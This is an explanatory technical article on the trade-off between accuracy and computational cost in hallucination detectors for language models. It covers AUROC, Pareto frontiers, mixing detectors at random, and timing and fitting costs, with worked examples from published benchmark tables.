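# Trade-offs between accuracy and computational cost in hallucination detectors

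## What hallucination detectors read and how they are scored

A hallucination detector scores a language model's answer, with a higher score meaning the answer is more likely to be false or unsupported. Language models write fluently whether or not they have the facts right, so the wording of an answer is a poor guide to its truth. Some detectors do a single quick calculation on numbers the model has already produced, while others make the model answer the same question twenty times. Detectors also differ in accuracy, and those that use more computation are not reliably more accurate, so researchers plot accuracy against the amount of computation used.

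### What counts as a hallucination

"Hallucination" commonly means either that an answer is false about the world or that it lacks support in a source the model was given, such as a document to summarise. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the second meaning to machine translation, where researchers used the word for output unrelated to the text being translated. Work on summarisation kept that meaning, so a sentence with no basis in the document was a hallucination even if it was true. The first meaning spread as models became more capable and people asked them questions without providing a document.

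A hallucination can be a claim that is false about the world or one that contradicts a source text. A model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature has hallucinated in the first sense, since Jon Fosse won it. A model that summarises an article about a company missing its revenue forecast, and writes that the company beat the forecast, has hallucinated in the second. An answer can also be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. If a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, a model might reply that Holmes is fictional and has no address. Liu and colleagues point out that a summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination while a question-answering researcher might not. They propose specifying in advance what an answer's claims must agree with, and which reference takes precedence when two conflict.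 An answer then counts as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false by that reference, and a claim that the reference leaves open counts as unknown.

Some researchers define hallucination more broadly. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) includes reasoning errors, such as when a model counts a carrot among the fruit in a list and then gets the addition wrong. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the definition behind a benchmark shapes what it measures, so the choice of definition affects every score that follows. A detector that is good at spotting invented prize winners may be no use for detecting unfaithful summaries.

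### Scores, AUROC and thresholds

Researchers test a detector by having it score answers already labelled as hallucinated or correct. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detectors, labels each answer as a whole. This is the usual practice, though other work labels single sentences or facts. The benchmark's main measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one.

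For a small set this takes a minute by hand. Here are six invented answers:

| Answer | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | hallucinated | 0.9 |
| B | hallucinated | 0.7 |
| C | correct | 0.6 |
| D | hallucinated | 0.4 |
| E | correct | 0.3 |
| F | correct | 0.2 |

Three hallucinated answers (A, B and D) and three correct ones (C, E and F) make nine pairs. A and B score higher than all three correct answers, while D scores higher than E and F but lower than C. The hallucinated answer therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector would score it higher in all nine, for an AUROC of 1. A tie counts as half, so a detector that gave every answer the same score would get 0.5, the level of chance.

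AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it is 0.89 here whatever score threshold is used to flag answers. Anyone who wants to act on the scores, say by withholding suspicious answers, has to choose a threshold. At 0.5, the detector flags A, B and C. It catches two of the three hallucinations, a true positive rate of 2/3, and wrongly flags one of the three correct answers, a false positive rate of 1/3. A threshold together with the two rates it yields is called an operating point. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 also catches D without adding false alarms. Raising it to 0.65 removes the false alarm but still misses D.

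Flach (2016), in *ROC Analysis*, gives a larger example with ten positives and ten negatives. In his table, the positive scores higher in 80 of the 100 positive-negative pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. A threshold of 0.5 gives a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3, and a threshold of 0.65 gives rates of 0.6 and 0.1. Plotting the two rates against each other for all possible thresholds traces the ROC curve, and the AUROC is the area under it. Which threshold to use depends on how much worse a missed hallucination is than a false alarm, which the AUROC does not reflect.

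### What happens inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends it through a stack of layers, each of which updates the list. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Llama 3.1 8B, which much of this research uses, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run of the network over its input is called a forward pass, and computation is usually measured in forward passes.

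Detectors often boil the probabilities down to an entropy, which measures how undecided the model is at one position:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, the entropy is about 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If it puts 99% on one of them and 1% on the other, the entropy drops to about 0.06.

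Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, one token at a time. According to the online guide *All About Transformer Inference*, the model first processes the prompt and stores intermediate results in a cache. It then picks a token, passes it through the network using the cache, and repeats these steps for each new token. An answer of n tokens therefore takes n sequential calls to the model, and the model never goes back to revise a token.

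A diffusion language model works differently. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, explain the simplest kind, which starts from a sequence consisting entirely of masks, or blanks. At each step the network proposes tokens for all the blanks, keeps a small number of its proposals, and leaves the rest blank for the next step. After T of these denoising steps no blanks remain. The number of forward passes follows T and not the length of the answer, so a diffusion model might produce 100 tokens in 25 passes where an autoregressive model needs 100. (The comparison flatters diffusion somewhat, since each of its passes covers many positions at once and so involves more work.)

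"Refines the whole sequence" is a simplification for many current models. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes a model that refines blocks of 256 tokens and completes around 20 tokens per forward pass on average. Within each block, the model still refines all the tokens together.

An autoregressive model gives a detector one set of probabilities per token, produced when the model writes that token, while a diffusion model gives it a set for every position at every step. With 100 positions and 25 steps, the detector can compute 2,500 entropies, many of them for positions where the token may still change.

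### Three families of detector

Qian, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *DynHD*, sort the detectors they compare into output-based, latent-based and trajectory-based methods.

**Output-based** detectors use only the model's text or its final token probabilities. SelfCheckGPT asks the model the same question several times and checks whether the other answers support or contradict the first. It needs only text, so it works even with commercial models that return nothing else. Perplexity requires token probabilities. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the answer, so it is higher when the model gave those tokens low probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give a perplexity of about 2.4. If the third probability were 0.9, the perplexity would be about 1.2.

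Both methods treat uncertainty as a sign of error and look nothing up, so they will tend to miss a mistake that the model makes confidently and repeats every time. Qian and colleagues blame confident errors on multiple-choice questions for the uneven results of output-based methods in their tests. Their numbers only partly fit that explanation. On the diffusion model LLaDA, semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of repeated answers vary, fell below chance on multiple-choice questions, with an AUROC of about 0.44. But perplexity did better on those questions, at about 0.65, than on the two open-ended sets, where it stayed close to 0.5.

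**Latent-based** detectors use the model's internal activations at a fixed place, such as one layer. SAPLMA is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states from statements they already know to be true or false. It takes the hidden states from a new answer and returns a score. This requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which in practice means a model that has downloadable weights or that the operator runs itself.

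Detectors with more access to the model are not much more accurate on average. Li and colleagues grouped detectors by access and, on Llama 3.2 3B, found mean AUROCs of 0.661 for those that need only text, 0.665 for those that also use probabilities and 0.659 for those that use internals. Scores varied far more within the last group than the means did between groups, with MIND at 0.75 and CCS at 0.57. The best detectors in the benchmark tend to use internals, so access raises the accuracy a detector can reach, but a detector can easily fail to benefit from it.

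**Trajectory-based** detectors use how a signal changes during the computation. In *TRE*, Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026) propose a simple example for diffusion models. At each denoising step, their method adds up the entropies of the tokens that the model reveals. It then combines these totals, giving more weight to later steps, because they found that hallucinated and correct answers look nearly alike early in denoising and separate towards the end.

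In an invented example, two answers are each revealed over four steps. The entropies of the newly revealed tokens sum to 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 at successive steps in the first answer, and to the same values in reverse order in the second. The unweighted total is 2.6 for both. Weighting the steps by 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 4.8 for the first answer, which became more certain, and 8.2 for the second, which became less certain. The method requires no training, hidden states or second answer, but it can't be used with a service that returns only the finished text, because it needs the probabilities from every denoising step.

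The family names conflate what a detector reads with whether it tracks how those values change. HALT, the detector from Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, reads 20 log-probabilities for each token of an answer, covering the chosen token and the leading alternatives. This input would group it with perplexity, but HALT treats the values as a time series. Shuffling an answer's token probabilities may therefore change its HALT score, while its perplexity stays the same. This makes HALT trajectory-based, although it needs only the token probabilities that many services already return. ICR Probe, another detector in the OpenHalDet benchmark, is also trajectory-based, but it tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer, which requires full access to the model's internals.

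| What it reads | Ignores the course | Follows the course |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | SelfCheckGPT | |
| Token probabilities | Perplexity | TRE (over denoising steps), HALT (over tokens) |
| Internals | SAPLMA | ICR Probe (over layers) |

A detector's place in this grid does not determine how much computation it needs, and a detector that runs on every answer spends that computation on the correct ones too. Among the detectors that *PARALLAX* (2026) timed, the fastest took about 2 milliseconds per prompt and several others took more than a second. Checking a million answers would take 33 minutes of computing at 2 milliseconds each, and about two weeks at 1.2 seconds each. Methods that query the model again can need even more computation. The version of SelfCheckGPT that Shapiro and colleagues compare with HALT generates 20 extra answers for each one it checks, then runs a second model to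 compare them. On a diffusion model, every extra answer requires repeating the whole denoising process, as Qian and colleagues note. Li and colleagues found that obtaining the evidence, above all by repeated generation, often takes much more computation than scoring it.

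## Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Extra computing time is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy. Many published detectors are both slower and less accurate than another detector in the same comparison, so someone who cares only about speed and accuracy can ignore them. Removing them usually leaves a short list in which a more accurate detector is always slower.

### Definitions and a sorting rule

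Write $c_i$ for the cost of detector $i$ and $a_i$ for its accuracy. Detector $i$ dominates detector $j$ if

$$c_i \le c_j \quad\text{and}\quad a_i \ge a_j, \quad\text{with at least one of the two strict.}$$

The Pareto frontier is the set of detectors that no other detector in the comparison dominates. *ESCROW* (2026), which applies the same rule to skill sets for AI agents, negates cost so that higher is better on both axes. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and the two are not identical.

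In many pairs of detectors, one uses less compute and the other is more accurate. Neither dominates, so the choice depends on the compute budget. Dominance is transitive, so at least one detector on the frontier dominates each detector off it. If only compute and accuracy matter, it is therefore enough to consider the detectors on the frontier.

With one cost axis and one accuracy axis, finding the frontier takes a single pass through a sorted list:

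1. Sort the detectors by cost, cheapest first. If two cost the same, put the more accurate one first.
2. Go down the list, keeping track of the highest accuracy so far.
3. Keep a detector if its accuracy is above that figure. Otherwise drop it.

This works because everything earlier in the list costs no more. If something earlier is also at least as accurate, it dominates. Nothing later in the list can dominate, since it either costs more or costs the same and is no more accurate. (Two detectors with identical cost and accuracy are an exception. Neither dominates the other, but the procedure keeps only one.)

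### The PARALLAX table, sorted

*PARALLAX* lists AUROC, time and memory for detectors running on Llama 3.3 70B, tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The times leave out the shared work of extracting hidden states. Adding the same amount to every row would not change the order, so the frontier would stay the same. Thirteen detectors have a time in milliseconds:

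| Detector | Time per prompt (ms) | AUROC | Best AUROC among faster detectors | Keep? | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT-logp | 2.1 | 0.615 | none | yes | 11 |
| HaMI | 14.6 | 0.609 | 0.615 | no | 689 |
| SEPs | 89 | 0.520 | 0.615 | no | 108 |
| ACT | 105 | 0.491 | 0.615 | no | 161 |
| SAPLMA | 111 | 0.751 | 0.615 | yes | 635 |
| MIND | 147 | 0.526 | 0.751 | no | 136 |
| HalluShift | 222 | 0.429 | 0.751 | no | 165 |
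| HaloScope | 387 | 0.509 | 0.751 | no | 343 |
| DRIFT-concat | 541 | 0.737 | 0.751 | no | 2,539 |
| LVA | 953 | 0.557 | 0.751 | no | 1 |
| DRIFT | 1,191 | 0.729 | 0.751 | no | 4,243 |
| DVP | 1,809 | 0.580 | 0.751 | no | 1 |
| LT-SVD | 3,377 | 0.545 | 0.751 | no | 1 |

Only DRIFT-logp and SAPLMA are Pareto-optimal. *PARALLAX* also lists DRIFT-concat, which looks like a mistake because SAPLMA dominates it, with a higher AUROC in about a fifth of the time. The paper leaves out the full version of DRIFT, which compares hidden states across several layers, because DRIFT-concat offers comparable accuracy in less than half the time. The same reasoning excludes DRIFT-concat in favor of SAPLMA.

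The paper's table gives no times for five other methods, which need the whole model at test time. All five have lower AUROCs than SAPLMA, so each would have to take less than SAPLMA's 111 ms to be on the frontier. P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is true, is the strongest candidate, with an AUROC of 0.679. PRISM, at 0.628, is also a candidate. The other three have lower AUROCs than DRIFT-logp, so they would have to take less than its 2.1 ms. This rules out SelfCheckGPT, which takes about ten minutes of GPU time per prompt, according to the paper.

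### Ties in accuracy

An AUROC is computed from a finite set of answers, so a lead of a percentage point or two may be due to chance. Researchers often estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and recompute the AUROC. They repeat this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The range is 0.727 to 0.773 for SAPLMA and 0.713 to 0.762 for DRIFT-concat. *PARALLAX* calls the two detectors statistically indistinguishable.

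DRIFT-concat belongs on the frontier only if it is more accurate than SAPLMA, so the overlap between their accuracy ranges is not enough to keep it there. If their true accuracies are equal, SAPLMA still dominates because it is faster. A rough calculation that treats the two ranges as independent puts the chance that DRIFT-concat is more accurate at about one in five. The overlap does weaken the claim that SAPLMA is better on both counts, since it was faster in this test but is only probably no less accurate.

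*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) trains a probe on the hidden states of a second model, the observer, which reads a finished answer together with its source documents. Across four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters, AUROC rises with size from 0.879 to 0.894 and time rises from 60 to 198 ms, so none of the four probes dominates another. But the AUROC ranges for the smallest observer (0.865 to 0.892) and the largest (0.881 to 0.907) overlap. If all four probes were really equally accurate, only the fastest would stay on the frontier.

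Checking whether two detectors' ranges overlap is a crude way to tell whether their scores differ. Detectors scored on the same answers tend to get the same ones wrong, so the difference between them can vary less than either score does. Bootstrapping the difference is a better test. Rathmayr and colleagues did this for two ways of training their probe and found differences of only 0.006 to 0.010. Every range for the difference excluded zero, even though the range for a single probe is about 0.026 wide. SAPLMA's lead of 0.014 might or might not pass the same test.

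### Memory as a third axis

Dominance extends to any number of axes. With memory included, one detector dominates another if it is at least as fast, is at least as accurate and uses no more memory, and is strictly better on at least one of the three.

On the PARALLAX figures, DRIFT-logp and SAPLMA remain on the frontier, and LVA and DVP are now on it too. LVA and DVP each use 1 MB, less than the 11 MB of DRIFT-logp, so neither of the original two detectors can dominate them any more. LVA is faster than DVP but less accurate, so neither dominates the other. LT-SVD also uses 1 MB but is not on the frontier, because it is slower and less accurate than both. DRIFT-concat is not on the frontier either, because SAPLMA uses a quarter of its memory.

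The frontier has doubled in size, but the new detectors on it are hard to recommend. LVA takes about 450 times as long as DRIFT-logp and has a lower AUROC, and it saves only 10 MB on a machine that is running a model of tens of gigabytes. Adding axes generally causes this problem, because a weak detector can join the frontier by being best on a new axis, while a detector already on the frontier can drop off only if it was exactly tied with another on all the earlier axes. With enough axes, almost every detector is therefore on the frontier.

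Treating memory as a limit often makes more sense. With a limit of 1 GB, the frontier for time and accuracy again consists of DRIFT-logp and SAPLMA. With a limit of 100 MB, only DRIFT-logp remains. LVA and DVP matter only when less than 11 MB is available.

### Reading the plot

Plots of this trade-off usually have cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, so the best corner is the top left. A detector dominates every detector below it and to its right. Some papers plot the error rate instead of accuracy, which moves the best corner to the bottom left.

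The frontier is a step function. In the PARALLAX case, the best available accuracy is 0.615 from 2.1 ms to 111 ms per prompt, then jumps to 0.751 and stays there at longer times. Allowing 50 ms per prompt instead of 3 ms doesn't improve accuracy, because no detector in that range does better.

Cost axes are often logarithmic, so that equal distances represent equal ratios. The times in the table run from 2.1 to 3,377 ms, and on an ordinary axis the seven fastest detectors would all fall in the leftmost 7%. A logarithmic axis spreads them out without changing which detectors are on the frontier, since that depends only on their order. But it makes absolute differences harder to judge. The gap between DRIFT-logp and SAPLMA looks almost four times as wide as the gap between DRIFT and LT-SVD, although the first is 109 ms and the second is more than two seconds. A logarithmic axis also cannot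 show a cost of zero, which is awkward for detectors that add almost no cost.

### What a frontier depends on

A frontier holds only for the detectors, data and hardware in the comparison, and a change in any of these can redraw it.

Take the set of detectors first. Besides their four probes, Rathmayr and colleagues test LettuceDetect, a text classifier that marks unsupported passages. Its small version (53 ms, 0.840) is on the frontier along with all four probes. They also average the score of the 3B probe with that of the large LettuceDetect, which gives an AUROC of 0.915 in 81 ms if the two run side by side on separate GPUs. This one combination dominates the three larger probes. On a single GPU, however, the two parts have to run one after the other, which takes 141 ms. The 7B and 8B probes, at about 120 ms, then return to the frontier. (In a test on two GPUs the parts slowed each other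 down, so 81 ms is a minimum.)

Dominance can also depend on the inputs used for timing. On the answers used for the accuracy test, the 3B probe dominates the large LettuceDetect because it is more accurate and takes 60 ms rather than 81 ms. Averaged over a larger set that includes many shorter inputs, the probe is slower, at 49 ms to LettuceDetect's 37 ms, so it no longer dominates. MiniCheck, also in the table, took 131 ms, but on a much older graphics card than the rest. Rathmayr and colleagues mark that time as not comparable, so a new measurement is needed to tell whether MiniCheck is on the frontier.

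Changing the test data has just as large an effect. Besides TruthfulQA, *PARALLAX* reports AUROCs on HaluBench, a set of questions from several domains. If the times carry over to HaluBench, the frontier consists of DRIFT-logp (0.76), HaMI (0.87), SAPLMA (0.911) and DRIFT (0.915). HaMI missed the frontier on TruthfulQA by 0.006, but here it scores about 0.11 above DRIFT-logp. DRIFT-concat ties with SAPLMA at 0.911 but is again off the frontier because it is slower.

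DRIFT-concat does better on other models, beating SAPLMA on TruthfulQA for eight of the paper's twelve, with a lead of 0.11 on Qwen3 32B. The timings cover only Llama 3.3 70B, but if SAPLMA is also faster on those eight, DRIFT-concat belongs on the frontier for each of them. Li and colleagues found similar reversals. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained to predict semantic entropy from hidden states averages 0.778 across their datasets, against 0.732 for perplexity. On Qwen3 8B, the probe drops to 0.622, behind perplexity at 0.648. Perplexity also takes very little computation, so the probe is hard to justify on Qwen3 8B, though it is worth considering on Llama 3.1 8B.

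For the same reasons, points from different papers don't belong on one plot. *PARALLAX* reports an AUROC of 0.526 for MIND on TruthfulQA. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, MIND reaches 0.773 with Llama 3.1 8B on questions from the same source and narrowly beats SAPLMA. The model, the answers and the implementation all differ, so MIND's position on a combined plot would depend heavily on which result was used.

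### Mixing two detectors at random

A user can combine two detectors by randomly choosing which one checks each answer. Suppose a fast detector takes 10 ms per answer and catches 40% of hallucinations, while a slow one takes 200 ms and catches 80%. Their thresholds are set so that each wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. If a coin toss decides which detector checks each answer, about 500 of every 1,000 hallucinated answers go to each detector. The fast one catches about 200 and the slow one about 400, so together they catch 60%, at an average of 105 ms per answer. The false positive rate is still 10% because both detectors have that rate.

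More generally, suppose a random share $p$ of answers goes to detector B and the rest to detector A. If their true positive rates at the chosen false positive rate are $t_A$ and $t_B$, then

$$\text{true positive rate} = (1-p)\,t_A + p\,t_B, \qquad \text{average cost} = (1-p)\,c_A + p\,c_B.$$

As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along the straight line between the two operating points. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) proves the same result for error rate and cost. The proof requires only that averages combine linearly, which they do if the coin toss is independent of the answer.

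A third detector takes 105 ms and catches 55% of hallucinations at the same false positive rate. Neither of the others dominates it, since the fast one catches fewer and the slow one takes longer. It is therefore on the Pareto frontier, even though the coin toss catches 60% in the same average time.

Some researchers draw the frontier as a convex hull, which keeps only the points that no line between two other points passes above. In ROC analysis, *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* uses the hull to find the classifiers that could be optimal for some combination of error costs and class frequencies. *Convex Hull-Based Multi-objective Genetic Programming for Maximizing ROC Performance* (2013) points out that sorting by dominance alone can keep a classifier that adds nothing to the hull. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) apply the convex version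 to the cost and accuracy of AI agents. The second paper also includes the point with zero cost and zero accuracy, because one can always choose not to deploy an agent. For hallucination detectors, the corresponding zero-cost option is to flag answers at random, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

AUROC needs more care than the true positive rate because it compares scores within pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer, and two detectors may use different scales. Suppose half the answers go to DRIFT-logp and half to SAPLMA, and every SAPLMA score is higher than every DRIFT-logp score. In a quarter of the pairs, SAPLMA scored the hallucinated answer and DRIFT-logp the correct one, so the ranking is always right. In another quarter the reverse holds, so the ranking is always wrong. In the remaining pairs, the same detector scored both answers, so the detectors' own AUROCs of 0.615 and 0.751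 apply. The overall AUROC is (1 + 0 + 0.615 + 0.751)/4, or about 0.59, which is worse than either detector alone.

Rescaling fixes this. Each score can be replaced by the share of known correct answers that score lower on the same detector. A given threshold then produces the same false positive rate for both detectors, the ROC curve of the mixture is the average of the two curves, and its AUROC falls on the straight line, at 0.683 for an even split. (On a logarithmic cost axis the line looks curved. The point that appears halfway between 2.1 and 111 ms is about 15 ms, where a mixture has gained only 12% of the difference in accuracy.)

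*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of small language models, includes a frontier point that lies below the line between two other detectors. One of those two checks answers with a separate text classifier, makes no extra calls to the language model, and has an AUROC of 0.584. The other, self-evaluation, makes five calls and has an AUROC of 0.688. The point below the line is the paper's proposed router, which chooses a detector for each answer based on the answer's estimated risk. The router averages about three calls and has an estimated AUROC of 0.634. None of the detectors dominates it. But sending a random 60% of answers to self-evaluation and the rest to the classifier also averages three calls, and the line at that point is at 0.584 + 0.6 × 0.104, or 0.646, which is higher than the router's AUROC.

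The shortfall comes from the router's choice of detectors. The router sends a quarter of answers to self-consistency, which also makes five calls but has an AUROC of only 0.638. The 0.634 figure matches the average of the three detectors' AUROCs, weighted by the share of answers each one receives. It therefore leaves out any benefit from picking out the answers that most need a careful check, and a measured result could be higher or lower.

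A frontier may include many points that aren't the best choice at any fixed exchange rate between quality and cost, but removing them may make little difference. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026), which compares ways of assigning language models to the steps of a larger task, found that only 6 of 15 frontier points on one dataset were best at any such rate. Dropping the other nine reduced the area under the frontier by 0.00066, on a scale where the area can't exceed 1.

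Such a point can still be worth keeping, because the line describes averages. The mixture in the coin-toss example averages 105 ms, but half the answers take 10 ms and half take 200 ms. A service that has to check every answer within 150 ms can't use that mixture, but it can use the third detector, which takes a steady 105 ms.

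## What counts as cost

A detector's place on the accuracy-cost frontier depends on how researchers measure its cost. In the OpenHalDet benchmark, LN-Entropy takes 0.03 ms per answer if only the final calculation is counted, but about 4.4 seconds if the time to generate the five extra answers it needs is included.

### Passes, tokens, compute and latency

Forward passes are a convenient unit, but they vary in size. A model that writes a 45-token answer makes about 45 passes, each handling one new token. A detector that feeds the finished answer back through the same model, to read its hidden states, needs only one pass for all 45 tokens. The amount of arithmetic is nearly the same. As a rule of thumb, a model with $P$ parameters that processes $n$ tokens performs about

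$$2 \times P \times n$$

arithmetic operations. For a model with 3 billion parameters, 45 tokens come to about 270 billion operations, whether in one pass or 45. The single pass is much faster, though, because a GPU can work on all the tokens at once. (The rule ignores the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text, and a detector that reads an answer again usually has to process the prompt again too.)

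The number of calls to the model is a crude measure of computational cost. OpenHalDet includes two detectors that make one extra call per answer. Verbalized confidence, which asks the model for a number between 0 and 1, generates an average of 3.2 tokens per answer and takes 10.9 seconds for 100 answers. Self-evaluation, which asks the model to grade its own answer, generates an average of 68.3 tokens and takes 173.9 seconds. Counting calls would assign both detectors the same cost, although self-evaluation takes about 16 times as long.

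The number of extra generated tokens is a better guide in this case, but only for comparing detectors that use the same model. By the rule above, a token from a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 23 times as much arithmetic as one from a 3-billion-parameter model. Some detectors also do substantial work without generating tokens. For example, one version of SelfCheckGPT takes about 51 ms to compare each answer with extra answers that have already been generated.

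Latency is the time a user waits, while total compute is the work the hardware does. Latency matters for a service that withholds suspicious answers, because users see nothing until the detector has finished. For a company that checks last month's answers overnight, latency hardly matters and total compute determines the bill.

### Fitting and labelling

Some detectors also have a one-off cost. A probe needs labelled examples and a training run before it can score anything. If fitting costs $F$, the detector then serves $N$ answers, and each answer adds a marginal cost $m$, the cost per answer is

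$$C(N) = \frac{F}{N} + m.$$

Suppose a probe costs $500 in labels and $100 in computing to fit, plus $0.0001 per answer to run, while a sampling detector needs no fitting but costs $0.0025 per answer.

| Answers served | Probe, per answer | Sampling, per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.0601 | $0.0025 |
| 250,000 | $0.0025 | $0.0025 |
| 10,000,000 | $0.00016 | $0.0025 |

The probe is cheaper only above 250,000 answers. The example is in dollars because labels may involve human work, which can't be measured in GPU seconds.

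Labelling can be a large part of $F$. In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had each of four models answer questions from four datasets, about 37,600 questions in all. To label the answers, they first matched the text against reference answers, then ran an entailment model on the remainder, then used GPT-4o-mini for those still unresolved. They checked the answers with uncertain GPT-4o-mini labels by hand and discarded some. Most of this work has to be repeated for a new model because it gives different answers.

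A change of subject can also require refitting. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, trained SAPLMA on the hidden states of Qwen3 14B. Its AUROC on biomedical questions was 0.817 when they trained it on such questions, but only 0.553 when they trained it on three general datasets. $N$ is therefore the number of answers served before the next refit, which may be far smaller than the number served over the detector's lifetime.

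Researchers can sometimes shift a detector's computation from use to training. Mi and colleagues train two probes together. One reads the model's internal signals for an answer, and the other reads its signals while it labels that answer factual or false. A "factual" label is correct exactly when the answer is correct, and a "false" label is correct exactly when the answer is wrong. The training uses this rule to make the two probes consistent, and afterwards only the first one runs.

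The extra judgements are therefore a cost of fitting the detector. In the version that reads hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B, the joint training raised average accuracy from 75.4% to 77.5% without adding to the marginal cost. Running both probes raised it to 78.4%, but Mi and colleagues say this nearly doubles the model's inference cost.

### Warm and cold timing

A warm timing starts when the detector's inputs, such as hidden states, token probabilities or extra answers, are already stored. A cold timing also includes the time taken to produce them. *PARALLAX* times its detectors with the hidden states already extracted, so its figures are warm. OpenHalDet reports both.

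Including the time needed to compute a detector's inputs can change which detector is faster. With the inputs stored, perplexity takes 0.06 ms per answer and LN-Entropy takes 0.03 ms. LN-Entropy is also more accurate in the benchmark's computational cost runs, so it is better on both measures. When the inputs must be computed first, perplexity takes about 45 ms and LN-Entropy about 4,350 ms, nearly 100 times as long, so choosing LN-Entropy means giving up speed for accuracy.

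Whether to use the warm or cold figure depends on what the service would have produced anyway. An operator that runs its own model can save the token probabilities during generation, so perplexity adds little more than its warm time. Someone who receives only the finished text has to run a model over it to get probabilities, and should use the cold figure. The warm figure is rarely appropriate for LN-Entropy, because few services generate five extra answers to every question for another purpose.

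Caching a detector's inputs also takes storage. At two bytes per number, the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B for one token take about 262 kilobytes across all layers. A 100-token answer takes 26 megabytes, and a million such answers take 26 terabytes. A probe that reads one layer at one token needs only 8 kilobytes per answer. By default, OpenHalDet saves hidden states for only some of the middle layers and the last few tokens, which avoids most of this storage but rules out detectors that need other layers or tokens.

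### Sampling in parallel

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, generate ten answers to each question in a single batch and compute a score from the model's internal representations of them. They report that batching makes the cost grow more slowly than the number of answers, and that computing the score takes less than 1 ms per question. The slower growth is in time, since batching hardly changes the amount of arithmetic.

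Suppose each of the ten answers has 100 tokens. Generating them one after another takes 1,000 steps. In a batch, the model writes the next token of all ten answers at each step, so it needs only 100 steps. Each step takes somewhat longer, but usually far less than ten times as long, because a GPU generating a single answer spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory. A batch of ten reads the weights once per step for all ten answers. The model still processes 1,000 new tokens, and by the rule of thumb it performs the same number of operations. (Processing the prompt once for all ten saves a little.)

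On an idle machine, a sampling detector's extra answers use spare capacity. A busy service already batches requests from many users, so ten extra answers take up room that other requests could have used. Latency may still be acceptable, but the machine can serve fewer users. Low latency on an idle GPU therefore doesn't show that the detector is efficient at scale.

### Overhead alone or relative to generation

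A paper can report the detector's time alone, as a share of generation time, or added to generation time. Yao and colleagues propose QAOD, a probe that removes the component of the answer's hidden state that points in the same direction as the question's. They report that the detector adds 0.0126 seconds per question to the 0.64 seconds or so needed to generate the answer, an increase of about 2%.

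That percentage depends on the length of the answers as well as on the detector. With the same overhead, it would be about 13% if generation took 0.1 seconds and about 0.1% for a long answer that took 10 seconds.

Counting the time taken to generate the original answer also makes the relative difference between two detectors look much smaller. Yao and colleagues compare QAOD with SINdex, which generates ten answers and groups them by meaning. If each of the ten takes as long as the original, SINdex adds 6.4 seconds before any grouping, about 500 times the overhead of QAOD. With the original answer included, the totals are about 7.04 seconds for SINdex and 0.65 seconds for QAOD, a ratio of about 11.

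Batch size also affects the measured time per answer. Yao and colleagues processed 256 questions at a time on an A100 GPU. If 0.0126 seconds is an average over the batch, scoring the whole batch takes about 3.2 seconds. The average helps estimate how many answers a machine can check in a day, but an answer checked on its own could take longer.

### The OpenHalDet cost table

Li and colleagues measured the computational cost of the OpenHalDet detectors on Llama 3.2 3B, using one H800 GPU. They used four datasets: ARC-Challenge (science questions), CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (short Python programs). Each run covered up to 100 examples. Their main measure, Cost@100, is the time taken to process those examples, including preparing the detector's inputs. The published figures are averages over the four datasets.

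The table below leaves out three detectors that perplexity dominates.

| Detector | AUROC | Extra tokens per answer | Scoring only (ms per answer) | Cost@100 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.773 | 0 | 0.06 | 4.5 |
| SAPLMA | 0.583 | 0 | 0.76 | 4.6 |
| PRISM | 0.682 | 0 | 0.93 | 4.8 |
| SAR | 0.848 | 224.3 | 55.89 | 5.1 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.577 | 3.2 | 0.05 | 10.9 |
| MIND | 0.629 | 0 | 4.38 | 84.3 |
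| Self-evaluation | 0.748 | 68.3 | 0.20 | 173.9 |
| EigenScore | 0.731 | 224.3 | 7.54 | 433.7 |
| LN-Entropy | 0.815 | 224.3 | 0.03 | 435.3 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.768 | 224.3 | 5.62 | 435.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 0.770 | 224.3 | 50.81 | 441.1 |
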